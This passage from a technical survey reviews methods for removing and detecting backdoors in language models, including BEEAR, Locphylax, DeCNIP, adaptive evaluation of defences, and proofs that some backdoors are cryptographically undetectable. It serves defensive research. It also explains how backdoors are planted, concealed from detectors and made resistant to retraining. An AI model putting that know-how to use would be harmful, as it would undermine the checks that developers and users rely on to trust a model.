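A company that can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can treat the model as if it has one. Ordinary re-alignment does little to remove a backdoor because, without the trigger, the model already refuses the harmful requests used in training. Newer methods try to recreate part of the trigger's effect inside the model so that training or editing can act on the backdoor. These methods all require access to the model's weights.

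### Simulating the trigger's effect

BEEAR, proposed by Zeng and colleagues in 2024, targets safety backdoors most directly. They studied six backdoored models with different triggers and planting methods. The backdoor removed refusals in five of the models and made the sixth write insecure code. They recorded each model's activations at the 9th of its 32 layers, with and without the trigger, and plotted them in two dimensions. Within each model, the trigger moved the activations for different requests in roughly the same direction.

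If so, adding one fixed list of numbers, δ, to the activations has about the same effect as inserting the trigger. A defender can then search for δ instead of the trigger. This is much easier because the defender can improve δ in small steps, whereas a trigger consists of discrete tokens.

BEEAR alternates between two steps. The first looks for the shift that best produces unsafe answers:

δ* = the δ that minimises (1 ÷ N) Σᵢ [L(F(xᵢ, δ), hᵢ) − L(F(xᵢ, δ), sᵢ)]

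Here x₁ to x_N are harmful requests, hᵢ is the beginning of a compliant answer and sᵢ is a refusal. F(xᵢ, δ) is the model's output when the shift δ is added to its activations at one chosen layer. L is the loss, which is low when the model assigns an answer high probability. The best shift therefore makes compliance likely and refusal unlikely across all the requests.

Suppose that under one candidate shift the model gives a compliant first word a probability of 60% and a refusing one 5%. The losses are −ln 0.6 = 0.51 and −ln 0.05 = 3.00, so the candidate scores 0.51 − 3.00 = −2.49. A shift that left the model refusing 95% of the time would have a large positive score.

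The second step changes the weights, θ, so that the model refuses despite the shift:

θ* = the θ that minimises (1 ÷ N) Σᵢ L(F_θ(xᵢ, δ*), sᵢ) + (1 ÷ M) Σⱼ L(F_θ(zⱼ), aⱼ)

The first part rewards refusals under the shift. The second preserves the model's usefulness by training it on M ordinary prompts zⱼ with good answers aⱼ and no shift. BEEAR then searches for a new shift in the updated model and repeats both steps.

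BEEAR avoids both problems that tend to leave a backdoor in place after re-alignment. The shifted activations should resemble those of triggered requests, and the model gets the shifted examples wrong, so training has an error to correct. Vaccine also disturbs activations during training, but it does so to prepare a clean model for later fine-tuning rather than to find a weakness that may already exist.

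### Results on eight backdoored models

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight models with about 7 billion parameters. They used 400 AdvBench requests for the repair and the remaining 120 to test the seven models whose backdoors disabled refusals. The table gives attack success rates, as judged by GPT-4, and MT-Bench scores for usefulness.

| Backdoor | Attack success before | After BEEAR | Usefulness before | After BEEAR |
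|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, long trigger after the request | 83.3% | 4.2% | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Fine-tuning, short trigger after the request | 75.8% | 5.8% | 4.99 | 5.11 |
| Fine-tuning, long trigger before the request | 76.7% | 7.5% | 4.67 | 4.95 |
| Fine-tuning, short trigger before the request | 80.0% | 5.0% | 3.62 | 4.23 |
| Cao and colleagues' persistent design | 81.7% | 0% | 5.64 | 5.65 |
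| Preference data, first model | 95.0% | 0.8% | 2.96 | 4.10 |
| Preference data, second model | 91.7% | 0.8% | 3.92 | 4.17 |
| Insecure code | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks | 4.33 | 4.40 |

The paper reports that attack success for the preference-data backdoors fell from over 95% to under 1%, but this combines two ways of counting. If every reply without a typical refusal phrase counts as a success, the rates fell from 99.2% and 95% to 0.8% and 2.5%. The GPT-4 judge put both models below 1% afterwards, but it also gave lower rates at the start. The two methods differ little in their final rates, since 0.8% is one request out of 120 and 2.5% is three.

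On Llama-2-7b-chat, the strongest version of Cao and colleagues' persistent backdoor still worked on a quarter of AdvBench requests after the heaviest re-alignment. BEEAR reduced that rate to zero with no measurable loss of usefulness. Its search does not limit the size of the shift, which may be why it also worked on a trigger that moves activations unusually far.

The test covered only one model, though. Zeng and colleagues made their own version of the backdoor, which was weaker to begin with than the strongest one in the original study. They didn't try the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, where that backdoor survived re-alignment much better. Zero successes in 120 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.5%.

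A comparison on the first model in the table suggests that the shift itself matters. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same refusals and conversations reduced attack success from 83.3% to 29.2% after two passes through the data and to 20.8% after five, but by then usefulness had fallen from 4.69 to 4.39. BEEAR reduced attack success to 4.2% and raised usefulness to 5.18.

The gains in usefulness are less impressive given that planting the backdoors had damaged the models. The original Llama-2-7b-chat scores 6.37 on the same test, and none of its repaired versions scored above 5.65.

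### What BEEAR's defender has to know

Zeng and colleagues also tried to repair the model by searching for a trigger made of tokens. Unlike BEEAR, this method worked only if they had the trigger's length and position right. With the right length but the wrong position, the attack still succeeded 71.7% of the time. The searches took 10 to 23 hours on eight high-end processors, compared with about six minutes for BEEAR.

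The defender has to know roughly what kind of harm to look for. In another experiment, the team planted a backdoor using six categories of harmful request. BEEAR reduced the backdoor's success rate from 71.1% to 6.1% with requests from those categories, to 11.1% with AdvBench requests, and to 16.1% with requests from five different categories. The defence carried over to unfamiliar harms, but not completely. The researchers expect it to work less well if the attacker wants something other than a general loss of refusals, such as links to a particular website.

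The defender had unusual help in the insecure-code test, because the examples of bad code came from a part of the attacker's own dataset that the team had held back from training. A real defender would have to guess which vulnerabilities to include. The test also had only 17 tasks, so a repaired model that still wrote vulnerable code 16% of the time would pass them all about once in 20 attempts.

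### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

A defender can also plant their own backdoor and then remove it, hoping that this removes the attacker's backdoor too. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) call their version Locphylax in *Backdoor Collapse*.

In the first stage, the defender chooses two triggers and fine-tunes the suspect model to respond to both with the same harmless sentence. The attacker's trigger then often produces that sentence too, even though the training didn't include that trigger. In the second stage, the defender trains the model to respond normally to the two known triggers. If the model now processes all three triggers in the same way internally, this training should make it respond normally to the attacker's trigger too.

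To encourage a shared route, the first stage adds a term that pulls the activations for the two known triggers together:

Total loss = L_inj + α L_cluster

L_cluster = Σₖ averageᵢ [‖hᵢ − μₖ‖² + ‖hᵢ − μₖ′‖²]

L_inj is the ordinary training loss for planting the two backdoors while preserving normal answers. For each example i that contains trigger k, hᵢ is its final-layer activations, μₖ is the average for that trigger, and μₖ′ is the average for the other trigger. L_cluster is small when every example is close to both averages. α is a power of ten that keeps either loss from dominating. If L_inj starts at 2 and L_cluster at 300, α is 0.01, so L_cluster contributes 3 to the total.

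Lin and colleagues also found evidence that the original and new backdoors share a route through the model. In a backdoored Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the original trigger depended most on attention in layer 18. After the team planted the new backdoors, the original trigger depended most on layer 4, as the new triggers did. Disrupting a single attention head (one of the units that compute attention) in the most important layer reduced the original backdoor's success by about 40% on average before the planting and by about 94% after it.

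### How well Locphylax works

The paper's main result is that Locphylax reduced the average attack success rate from 96.6% to 4.41%. Fine-tuning on clean examples alone reduced it to 73.8%. These averages cover three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each tested with three triggers on a task that asked whether a sentence was positive or negative. The trigger made the model add a meaningless interjection to its answer. Locphylax left accuracy on the task almost unchanged.

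That behaviour is a harmless stand-in, and learning to drop an interjection may be easier than learning to refuse again. The paper's other tests included backdoors that did remove refusals. Locphylax left attack success rates between 0% and 8.25% on the preference-data models from Rando and Tramèr and on a separate attack that mislabelled news articles.

Another test used backdoors that make the model begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer anyway. Locphylax reduced their success rate from 96% to zero in one model and from 100% to zero in another. The test had only 26 samples, and several older defences also reached zero on one of the models, so the result is weak evidence about Locphylax in particular.

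The defence worked least well against a safety backdoor triggered by a grammatical pattern instead of particular words. After treatment, Llama-3-8B still answered 23.1% of triggered AdvBench requests. The defender's own triggers were fixed pieces of text, so the attacker's trigger may have been too different from them to affect the model in the same way. Lin and colleagues did not test that explanation.

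### When removing one backdoor removes another

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) further examines when removal transfers. The experiments used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight harmless backdoors, two in each of four classes. The backdoors switched the language to French or German, made the tone positive or negative, changed the text to capitals or lower case, or produced a fixed sentence.

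The team removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on text that contained its trigger followed by a normal continuation. They then tested all the others. As a control, they trained another copy of the model on similar text without triggers.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation. The control training had no effect on any of them, so further training alone doesn't explain the suppression. But removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors left the French one almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors were also the hardest to remove indirectly, since removing backdoors from the other classes left them working nearly every time.

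Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how each removal changes the model. For every attention head and feed-forward block ℓ, they measured how far removal shifted the activations on inputs containing a particular trigger b. They then compared the shifts from removing another backdoor, b′, with those from removing b itself:

CASD(b′, b) = Σ_ℓ |d_b′(ℓ) − d_b(ℓ)|

Here d is the average shift. Suppose that, on the same inputs, removing the French backdoor shifts three components by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02, removing the German one shifts them by 0.25, 0.12 and 0.02, and removing a fixed-sentence backdoor shifts them by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.15. The distance from the French removal is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.07 for the German removal and 0.28 + 0.09 + 0.13 = 0.50 for the fixed-sentence removal. The German removal changes the model in nearly the same way as the French one would, so it should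 work better than the fixed-sentence removal on the French backdoor.

The measured distances fit this explanation well. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was between 0.88 and 0.95, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Attack success usually stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply. However, the correlations use many steps from the same training runs, and both quantities tend to fall as a run proceeds, so the correlations don't show that similar shifts cause the transfer. A defender also can't calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation needs inputs that contain its trigger.

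Some of the transfer may have occurred only because the models learned to ignore strings of unusual words, since every trigger in the main experiment consisted of three such words. When the researchers replaced the trigger of the positive-tone backdoor with a row of emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the positive-tone one, although removing the emoji-triggered backdoor did weaken the French one. This test is inconclusive because the researchers had chosen a pair of backdoors that already showed weak transfer.

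The test closest to a defender's situation used Gaperon, whose two language-switching backdoors date from pretraining. Bouger and colleagues later added other backdoors, and removing the one that produced lower-case text also weakened the two original ones. A defender who arrives after the attacker can therefore sometimes weaken the attacker's backdoors by adding and then removing another, at least if they choose the right one to add.

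Removal itself barely lowered scores on three general benchmarks. The training that planted the backdoors had a larger effect, lowering the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 74.7 to 70.0. Control training without triggers started from this lower-scoring version and produced about the same score, and the researchers attribute the loss to the extra training text. A defender who used this approach would incur the losses from both stages.

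None of these backdoors affected refusals. If the method depends on the planted and unknown backdoors changing the model in similar ways, a defender worried about lost refusals should probably plant and then remove a backdoor that suppresses refusals, which neither team tried. The defender would also have to be sure that the removal worked, since a failure would leave the model with an extra safety backdoor.

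### Finding the parts that backdoors share

Removal can also start from the model's weights. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) first examines where a backdoor is stored by backdooring Llama-2-7B-Chat and then undoing the weight changes in selected parts of the network.

Undoing the changes to the feed-forward layers removed the backdoor, but undoing those to attention did not. Restoring fewer than 12 consecutive feed-forward layers out of 32 usually left the backdoor working. Even shuffling the changes between layers did not remove it. The model seems to store the link between trigger and response many times over, which makes it hard to remove by editing one place.

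Their method tries to find the parts of the model that learn such links in general:

1. The defender makes six pairs of models from the suspect. One model in each pair trains on clean examples plus a backdoor that the defender invents, and the other trains on the clean examples alone.
2. For each pair, the defender subtracts the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's. Both inherited any backdoor the attacker planted, so it largely cancels out, and the difference shows what learning a new backdoor changes.
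3. The defender scores each channel, meaning a small group of weights that act together, by how much it changed and whether it changed in the same direction each time.
4. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model and briefly fine-tunes it on about 200 clean examples to repair any damage.

The score for channel j is

sⱼ = average of ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ over the pairs i + λ × average of max(0, cos(Δᵢⱼ, Δₖⱼ)) over all combinations of pairs i and k

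where Δᵢⱼ is the channel's difference in pair i, and λ is 0.01. Take two pairs and a channel whose differences are (0.03, 0.04) and (0.04, 0.03). Both have length 0.05 and their cosine is 0.96, so the score is 0.05 + 0.0096 = 0.0596. A channel that changed just as much but in unrelated directions would score 0.05.

The comparison doesn't need a clean original, which is its main practical advantage over checking the weights directly. The table gives attack success rates when the defender has access to all the weights. The chat-model figures are averages over five attacks. Fine-pruning, an older method, removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs and then retrains the model.

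| Model | What the trigger caused | No defence | Fine-pruning | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Hostile replies | 28.2% | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Hostile replies | 52.4% | 17.9% | 3.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Hostile replies | 57.8% | 27.2% | 3.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Refusal of ordinary requests | 82.0% | 45.6% | 6.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Refusal of ordinary requests | 87.7% | 61.8% | 26.5% |
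| CodeLlama-7B | An added line of code | 67.4% | 14.7% | 2.0% |
| CodeLlama-13B | An added line of code | 76.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |

In the refusal tests, the trigger made the model refuse requests it should have answered, which is the reverse of a safety backdoor. The method did worst on these tests, and on the larger Llama model the backdoor still worked about a quarter of the time.

For hostile replies, some of the averages include attacks that barely worked to begin with. Two of the five attacks on the smaller Llama model succeeded less than 5% of the time without any defence. The success rate of the strongest attack on that model fell from 60% to 6.5%.

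The loss of usefulness was moderate. In the smaller Llama model, repairing one backdoor raised the MT-Bench score from 3.52 to 5.68, compared with 6.27 for the original model. Accuracy on school mathematics problems recovered only partly, from 13.6% to 17.6%, compared with 23% originally.

The phrase "without prior knowledge" in the title needs qualification. Li and Kim identified channels using invented backdoors that caused hostile replies, then tried those channels on an attack that caused refusals. The attack still succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 7.5% when the invented backdoors also caused refusals. Channels chosen for one attack did work on other triggers and planting methods with the same effect. A defender therefore doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need a good idea of what it does. A defender may be able to guess this for a safety backdoor, although Li and Kim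 didn't test one.

### Weakening the neurons that a trigger uses

DeCNIP, a method published in July 2026, changes far less of the model, and its developers tested it on backdoors that actually stop models from refusing. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues found that several backdoored models responded to fragments of their triggers, and that adding the trigger to a harmful request made it look more like a harmless one in the middle layers. They concluded that a defender doesn't need the real trigger, because any string with the same effect should reveal the neurons involved.

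DeCNIP therefore begins with an automated search for short strings that make the model respond to harmful requests as it does to harmless ones. The strings it found looked like gibberish and had little in common with the real triggers, but worked about as well. On Llama-2-7b-chat, they succeeded 80.3% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the real triggers. Some of the strings found could be ordinary jailbreaks that would also work on a clean model.

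The method then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with such a string, A_trig, with its average on harmful and harmless requests without one, A_norm. It marks a neuron if either condition holds:

- both values are positive, A_trig − A_norm > η and (A_trig − A_norm) ÷ A_norm > λ; or
- the two values have opposite signs and |A_trig − A_norm| > η.

In one of the sublayers, only the first condition applies. With η = 1 and λ = 0.25, a neuron that rises from 2 to 3.5 is marked, because it increased by 1.5, or 75%. One that rises from 10 to 11.5 isn't, because it increased by only 15%. One that rises from −0.4 to 0.9 is marked under the second condition. DeCNIP then multiplies the weights of the marked neurons, about 0.1% of all neurons on average, by a small factor, which weakens them without deleting them.

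The team planted backdoors in five models using four different attacks and tested the models on 712 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if one judge rated the reply unsafe and another confirmed that it followed the request.

| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 82.4% | 54.1% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.1% | 52.7% | 0.2% |
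| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| **Average** | **65.2%** | **22.6%** | **2.5%** |

These figures are for the original triggers. For the strings the search had found, the average after treatment was 2.9%. The models kept about 97% of their performance in tests of conversation, programming and everyday instructions. On Llama-2-70b-chat, much larger than any other model in these removal studies, average attack success fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

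Safety fine-tuning alone did nearly as well as DeCNIP on the Gemma and Qwen models, and slightly better on one of them. Those backdoors were evidently not very persistent, so removing them is weaker evidence for DeCNIP than its large improvement on the two Llama models.

The experiment also gave DeCNIP information that a real defender wouldn't have. The search accepted a string only if it worked at least 90% as often as the original trigger, which requires knowing how well that trigger worked. A defender could use a fixed threshold instead, but Li, Han and colleagues don't report how that would affect the result. How much the neurons are weakened also matters, because too much weakening badly damaged the models' programming and conversation, while too little let the backdoor return.

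The small number of neurons is compatible with Li and Kim's finding that models store backdoors redundantly. DeCNIP picks neurons from every layer according to how they react to a working trigger, so it can affect many copies of the link at once, whereas undoing the changes in a few neighbouring layers leaves the other copies intact.

### Which tests involved refusals

Only some of this evidence concerns safety backdoors directly.

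| Study | Tests with real loss of refusals | Tests with other behaviour | What the defender has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Seven models | Insecure code in one model | Refusals, compliant openings and ordinary conversations |
| Lin and colleagues | Preference-data models, delayed harmful answers and a grammatical trigger | An added interjection and wrong news labels | Two triggers and clean examples |
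| Bouger and colleagues | None | Language, tone, capitalisation and fixed sentences | A planted backdoor and ordinary text |
| Li and Kim | None | Hostile replies, unwanted refusals and an added line of code | Invented backdoors with a similar effect, and clean examples |
| Li, Han and colleagues | Six models | None | Harmful and harmless requests |

BEEAR and DeCNIP provide the most relevant evidence. Harmless stand-in behaviours are convenient because a program can check for a fixed sentence or a change of language, and nobody has to produce dangerous text. But results differ greatly between behaviours even within one study, as they did for Bouger and colleagues and for Li and Kim, so success on a stand-in is a poor guide to whether a method would restore refusals.

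### How should removal be measured?

All five studies judge removal mainly by attack success rate, which counts only the response the attacker wanted. The rate can therefore fall because the trigger now produces a different response, even though the backdoor is still there. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* calls this "rerouting" and lists it separately from removal. After the first stage of Locphylax, for example, the attacker's trigger often produces the defender's harmless sentence, so the attack fails but the trigger still affects the model's response. A better test would check whether the trigger changes the response in any way.

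Testing a repaired model only on the original trigger can also be misleading if other strings activate the same backdoor. A repair might block the exact phrase but not its fragments. In one of DeCNIP's backdoored Llama models, half of the trigger phrase worked about as well as the whole. Testing on both the original trigger and the strings found by the search, as in the DeCNIP evaluation, gives better evidence than testing on either alone.

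The choice of judge can also change the result. On one set of controversial requests, a model repaired with BEEAR had an attack success rate of 25% when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.5% when GPT-4 judged the responses. Counting refusal phrases can overstate an attack's success. A strict judge can overstate the repair, because a model too damaged to write a useful harmful answer appears to be repaired. A model that refuses everything also appears to be repaired. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless tests also show that the model is still useful for ordinary tasks and still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

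Even when a backdoor does weaken, the credited defence may not be the cause. Li and Kim re-examined CROW, a defence meant to make a model's processing more consistent from layer to layer. The published version made unusually large changes to the weights at each training step. With changes of a more typical size, CROW was much less effective, and ordinary fine-tuning with the original large changes also weakened the backdoor considerably. A fair comparison has to give each method the same data and similar training, and include ordinary fine-tuning as a control.

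A low rate may also be less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 2.5% chance of succeeding, 100 attempts would produce at least one harmful answer about 92% of the time. But the same few requests may succeed every time while the rest always fail, and researchers would need to test each request repeatedly to find out.

None of the five teams seems to have checked whether further training would restore a removed backdoor. Researchers who know the trigger could test this by training the repaired model and a clean one on the same small amount of poisoned data. If the repaired model relearned the backdoor much faster than the clean one learned it, the repair had probably suppressed the backdoor without erasing it.

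As with re-alignment, a defender who doesn't know the trigger needs some other way to decide when to stop. BEEAR stops when the usefulness score stabilises, which shows that the model has recovered but not that the backdoor is gone. DeCNIP's substitute strings are a more direct guide if they work through the same neurons as the real trigger. A defender could also plant a test backdoor in a copy of the model and see whether the treatment removes it. This would catch a treatment that doesn't work on the model at all, but passing the test wouldn't guarantee that the real backdoor is gone. Bouger and colleagues removed some backdoors from a model, but fixed-sentence backdoors in the same model kept working.

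## Do the defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Researchers have mostly tested filters, scanners and removal methods on backdoors that existed before the defence did. An attacker can read the paper describing a defence, and often download its code, before planting a backdoor. Adaptive evaluation means testing a defence against an attacker who knows how it works and has changed the attack in response.

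### What an adaptive test measures

Let S(a, D) be the success rate of attack a on a model protected by defence D. A conventional test picks an existing attack a₀ and reports S(a₀, D). But an attacker will use whatever works best, so the defender needs to know

max over a of S(a, D)

where a can be any attack that fits the attacker's access and budget. Since a₀ is one of those attacks, the conventional figure can't exceed the maximum and may be far below it. Suppose a defence cuts four older attacks to 5%, but a fifth, designed with the defence in mind, succeeds 80% of the time. The average is 20%, but the attacker will use the fifth attack, so the defender faces 80%.

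Failing a conventional test is therefore more informative than passing one. An informed attacker can copy any attack that gets past the defence, even one designed without knowledge of it, whereas a defence that stops such an attack may still fail against a modified version.

Li and colleagues want researchers to follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. In a backdoor defence, the key could be a random choice that the defender keeps private, such as the secret cue in BackdoorAlign. Li and colleagues also want researchers to test defended models against several attacks in succession.

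Defences against language-model backdoors are still rarely tested against an attacker who knows them. In one such test, by Haselhorst and colleagues, the attacker weakened the signal that activation matching detects, but the backdoor became much less reliable. A defence that attackers can evade can still be worth having if evading it makes the backdoor less effective. Such tests should therefore also report how often the modified backdoor works, how often the model refuses without the trigger, and how useful the model remains.

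Adaptive tests are most realistic for published models and adapters, because a publisher can run every public defence on a model before release and retrain it until it passes them all. Someone who poisons web text today can't know which defences a developer will use in two years. Even a publisher can't change copies that people have already downloaded, and defenders can scan those again whenever a better method appears.

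### Pairing attacks and defences from different stages

Li and colleagues ran five sets of experiments on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, pairing attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning. They didn't adapt the attacks to the defences, so the experiments show how well a defence works against attacks it wasn't built for.

Three of the sets used Cao and colleagues' persistent backdoor. One tested Antidote, which deletes the weights that seem to contribute most to harmful answers. Another tested Safe LoRA, which compares a base model with its safety-trained version and adjusts an adapter's changes to fit the difference between them. For these two defences, the table gives the share of 50 triggered harmful requests that each model answered.

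| Model | Before Antidote | After Antidote | Before Safe LoRA | After Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion, base | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama, 3 billion, base | 64% | 98% | 74% | 62% |
| Llama, 3 billion, instruction-trained | 84% | 44% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, base | 70% | 70% | 62% | 36% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, instruction-trained | 4% | 6% | 8% | 0% |

Antidote clearly helped on only one model. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model, it also raised the share of harmful requests answered without the trigger from 4% to 88%. As in the survey's re-alignment test, any reply without a refusal phrase counted as an answer, so Antidote's pruning may simply have broken the model. Safe LoRA reduced the attack's success on four of the five models and did little damage, but on three of them the backdoor still worked at least 36% of the time.

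The starting rates also varied widely between experiments. The backdoor worked on the instruction-trained Qwen model 4% and 8% of the time here, compared with 56% in the same survey's re-alignment test. On the Llama base model with 3 billion parameters, the starting rate ranged from 64% to 96%. Because success at planting the backdoor varied so much and each test used only 50 requests, a ten-point difference between two defences is little evidence that one is better.

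BEEAR's results also depended on the model when Li and colleagues tried it on this backdoor. Attack success fell from 52% to 0% on the Qwen base model, but only from 88% to 55% on the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model.

Another experiment used LoRATK, in which the attacker publishes a backdoored adapter that users combine with a harmless one. The instruction-trained Qwen model refused 98% to 99% of 99 harmful test requests before the attack and 9% to 10% afterwards. Its accuracy on ordinary reading questions fell by about one percentage point at most, so a user would probably not notice. Safe LoRA reduced the attack's success by 3 percentage points with one type of trigger and not at all with another. The Llama results are less informative because that model refused at most 2% of the requests even before the attack.

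The third set of tests with Cao and colleagues' backdoor evaluated BEAT, a detector for deployed models. BEAT joins each incoming prompt to a harmful request and measures how much the prompt changes the model's response to that request. Its developers had reported an average AUROC of 99.6% on backdoors that remove refusals. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%.

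In the new tests, BEAT's AUROC was 74% on the instruction-trained Llama model and 49% on the instruction-trained Qwen model. It was between 4% and 39% on the three base models. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, BEAT caught at most 2% of triggered prompts on any model.

An AUROC of 4% means that almost every triggered prompt scored lower than the clean ones, so reversing the score would have given 96%. But a defender with a single suspicious model wouldn't know whether to reverse it. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the base models' lack of safety alignment. That explanation fits the Qwen base model poorly, because after the backdoor training that model refused every untriggered harmful request in their other tests.

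The last set of tests applied Vaccine, BackdoorAlign or RepNoise (another method that hardens a model in advance) before the EmbedX attack, which changes how the model represents individual tokens. The backdoor makes the model misclassify text and doesn't affect refusals. It worked at least 98% of the time in all nine combinations of model and defence.

Defences applied after EmbedX did little better. Safe LoRA eliminated the backdoor in one of six tests, weakened it in two and left it almost intact in three. Antidote had almost no effect on the Llama models. It lowered attack success by 37 and 55 percentage points in two Qwen tests, but in the second the model's accuracy on clean text also fell from 48% to 37.5%.

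Some of these failures are unsurprising. BEAT checks for changes in refusals, and EmbedX doesn't cause any. Vaccine prepares a model for harmful fine-tuning data, not for an attacker who rewrites its token representations. A defender rarely knows which attack to expect, and a company that relies on one defence may be protected against only one type of attack.

The original EmbedX experiments, as Li and colleagues report them, came closer to an adaptive test. BEEAR reduced the success rate from 100% to 44.5% for a version of the attack without concealment, but only to 82% for a version trained to be harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues reported a backdoor that kept a high success rate against all seven defences they tried.

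### Attacks that didn't carry over either

Several published attacks also did much worse when Li and colleagues repeated them on current models. One was the weight-editing attack from their tests of Vaccine and BackdoorAlign. It had worked almost perfectly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but never succeeded more than 40% of the time on undefended newer models.

Their backdoors also failed to spread between languages in all 24 tests, although earlier work had reported success rates above 90%. In each test, the team poisoned 200 of the 2,000 training examples in English or Chinese and looked for the effect in the other languages. Some of the tests had little chance of showing any spread, because on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model the English poison worked no more than 1% of the time even in English. The Chinese poison worked much better in Chinese and still didn't spread, which is stronger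 evidence that the backdoors don't cross languages.

An attack on agents that run commands on a computer also proved fragile. Its designers had planted it in models of 6 to 13 billion parameters by training a small set of added weights. That didn't work on the smaller models Li and colleagues used, so they retrained all the weights.

With 156 poisoned examples and 156 clean ones, the trigger worked every time on all five models. But the malicious command also appeared in 5% to 100% of tasks without the trigger, which would have exposed most of the backdoors quickly. With 31 poisoned examples and the same 156 clean ones, the attack succeeded 90% of the time, with no false activations, on the smallest Llama model, but it never succeeded on the Qwen base model.

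One attack was meant to make models write negatively about a politician but had the opposite effect. Its designers had reported that 44.5% of responses were negative. In the new tests, none of the responses about the politician were negative and about 70% were positive. Li and colleagues suspect that the newer model they used to write the poisoned examples gave those examples a different tone.

These results are a good reason to doubt that every published attack threatens every current model. But the team mostly kept the original settings, and an attacker who sees an attack fail can adjust it and try again. A defender who doesn't know the trigger often can't tell that a defence has failed.

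### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Experiments can show that particular defences fail, but not that every possible defence would. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved results of that broader kind for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

Their definition compares an honest training algorithm with a dishonest one. The dishonest algorithm produces a model h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn any input x into a similar input x′ that h̃ classifies the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

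|P(T flags h̃) − P(T flags h)| is negligible

Here h is an honestly trained model. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size. A difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any such power. In the black-box version of the definition, the test can only submit inputs and read the answers. In the white-box version, it can also read every weight.

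The black-box theorem applies to any classifier and assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them. The proof links the trigger to a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester who found an input on which the original and backdoored models disagreed would have forged a signature, which the assumption rules out.

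Reading the weights doesn't help the tester find such an input either, although it might reveal that somebody has added something to the model. The backdoor is also "non-replicable", which means that seeing old triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, so a company that found one attack in its logs couldn't use it to predict the next.

The white-box theorem is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer in which the incoming weights are random and training changes only the final layer. One version assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers relies on the same problems. Another version assumes that a planted pattern in random data is hard to find.

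In both versions, the attacker uses honest data and the normal training procedure but tampers with the random numbers so that they contain a pattern that looks like noise to anyone without the key. A test that could distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one would solve the problem that the theorem assumes is hard.

The same paper shows that for any neural network, there is another of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives identical answers but can't be changed by gradient descent, the standard training method. Safety retraining would have no effect on a backdoor in such a network. But fine-tuning it for any other purpose would also have no effect, which would give its owner good reason to be suspicious.

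Goldwasser and colleagues also analysed a defence that averages a model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. It blocks the backdoor if these alterations are much larger than the change the trigger makes. This guarantee fails if the attacker knows how large the alterations are and can make the trigger's change larger. Larger alterations would protect against more triggers but make the model less accurate.

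### Which models can be defended while they run?

Even if nobody can tell that a model has a backdoor, it may be possible to recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game about a class F of functions that give yes-or-no answers:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
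2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The defender can read the whole function and request random inputs along with its answers to them. The trigger must be random because, if the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender would have no basis for calling either one the original.

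With unlimited computing power, the highest confidence a defender can achieve is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε))

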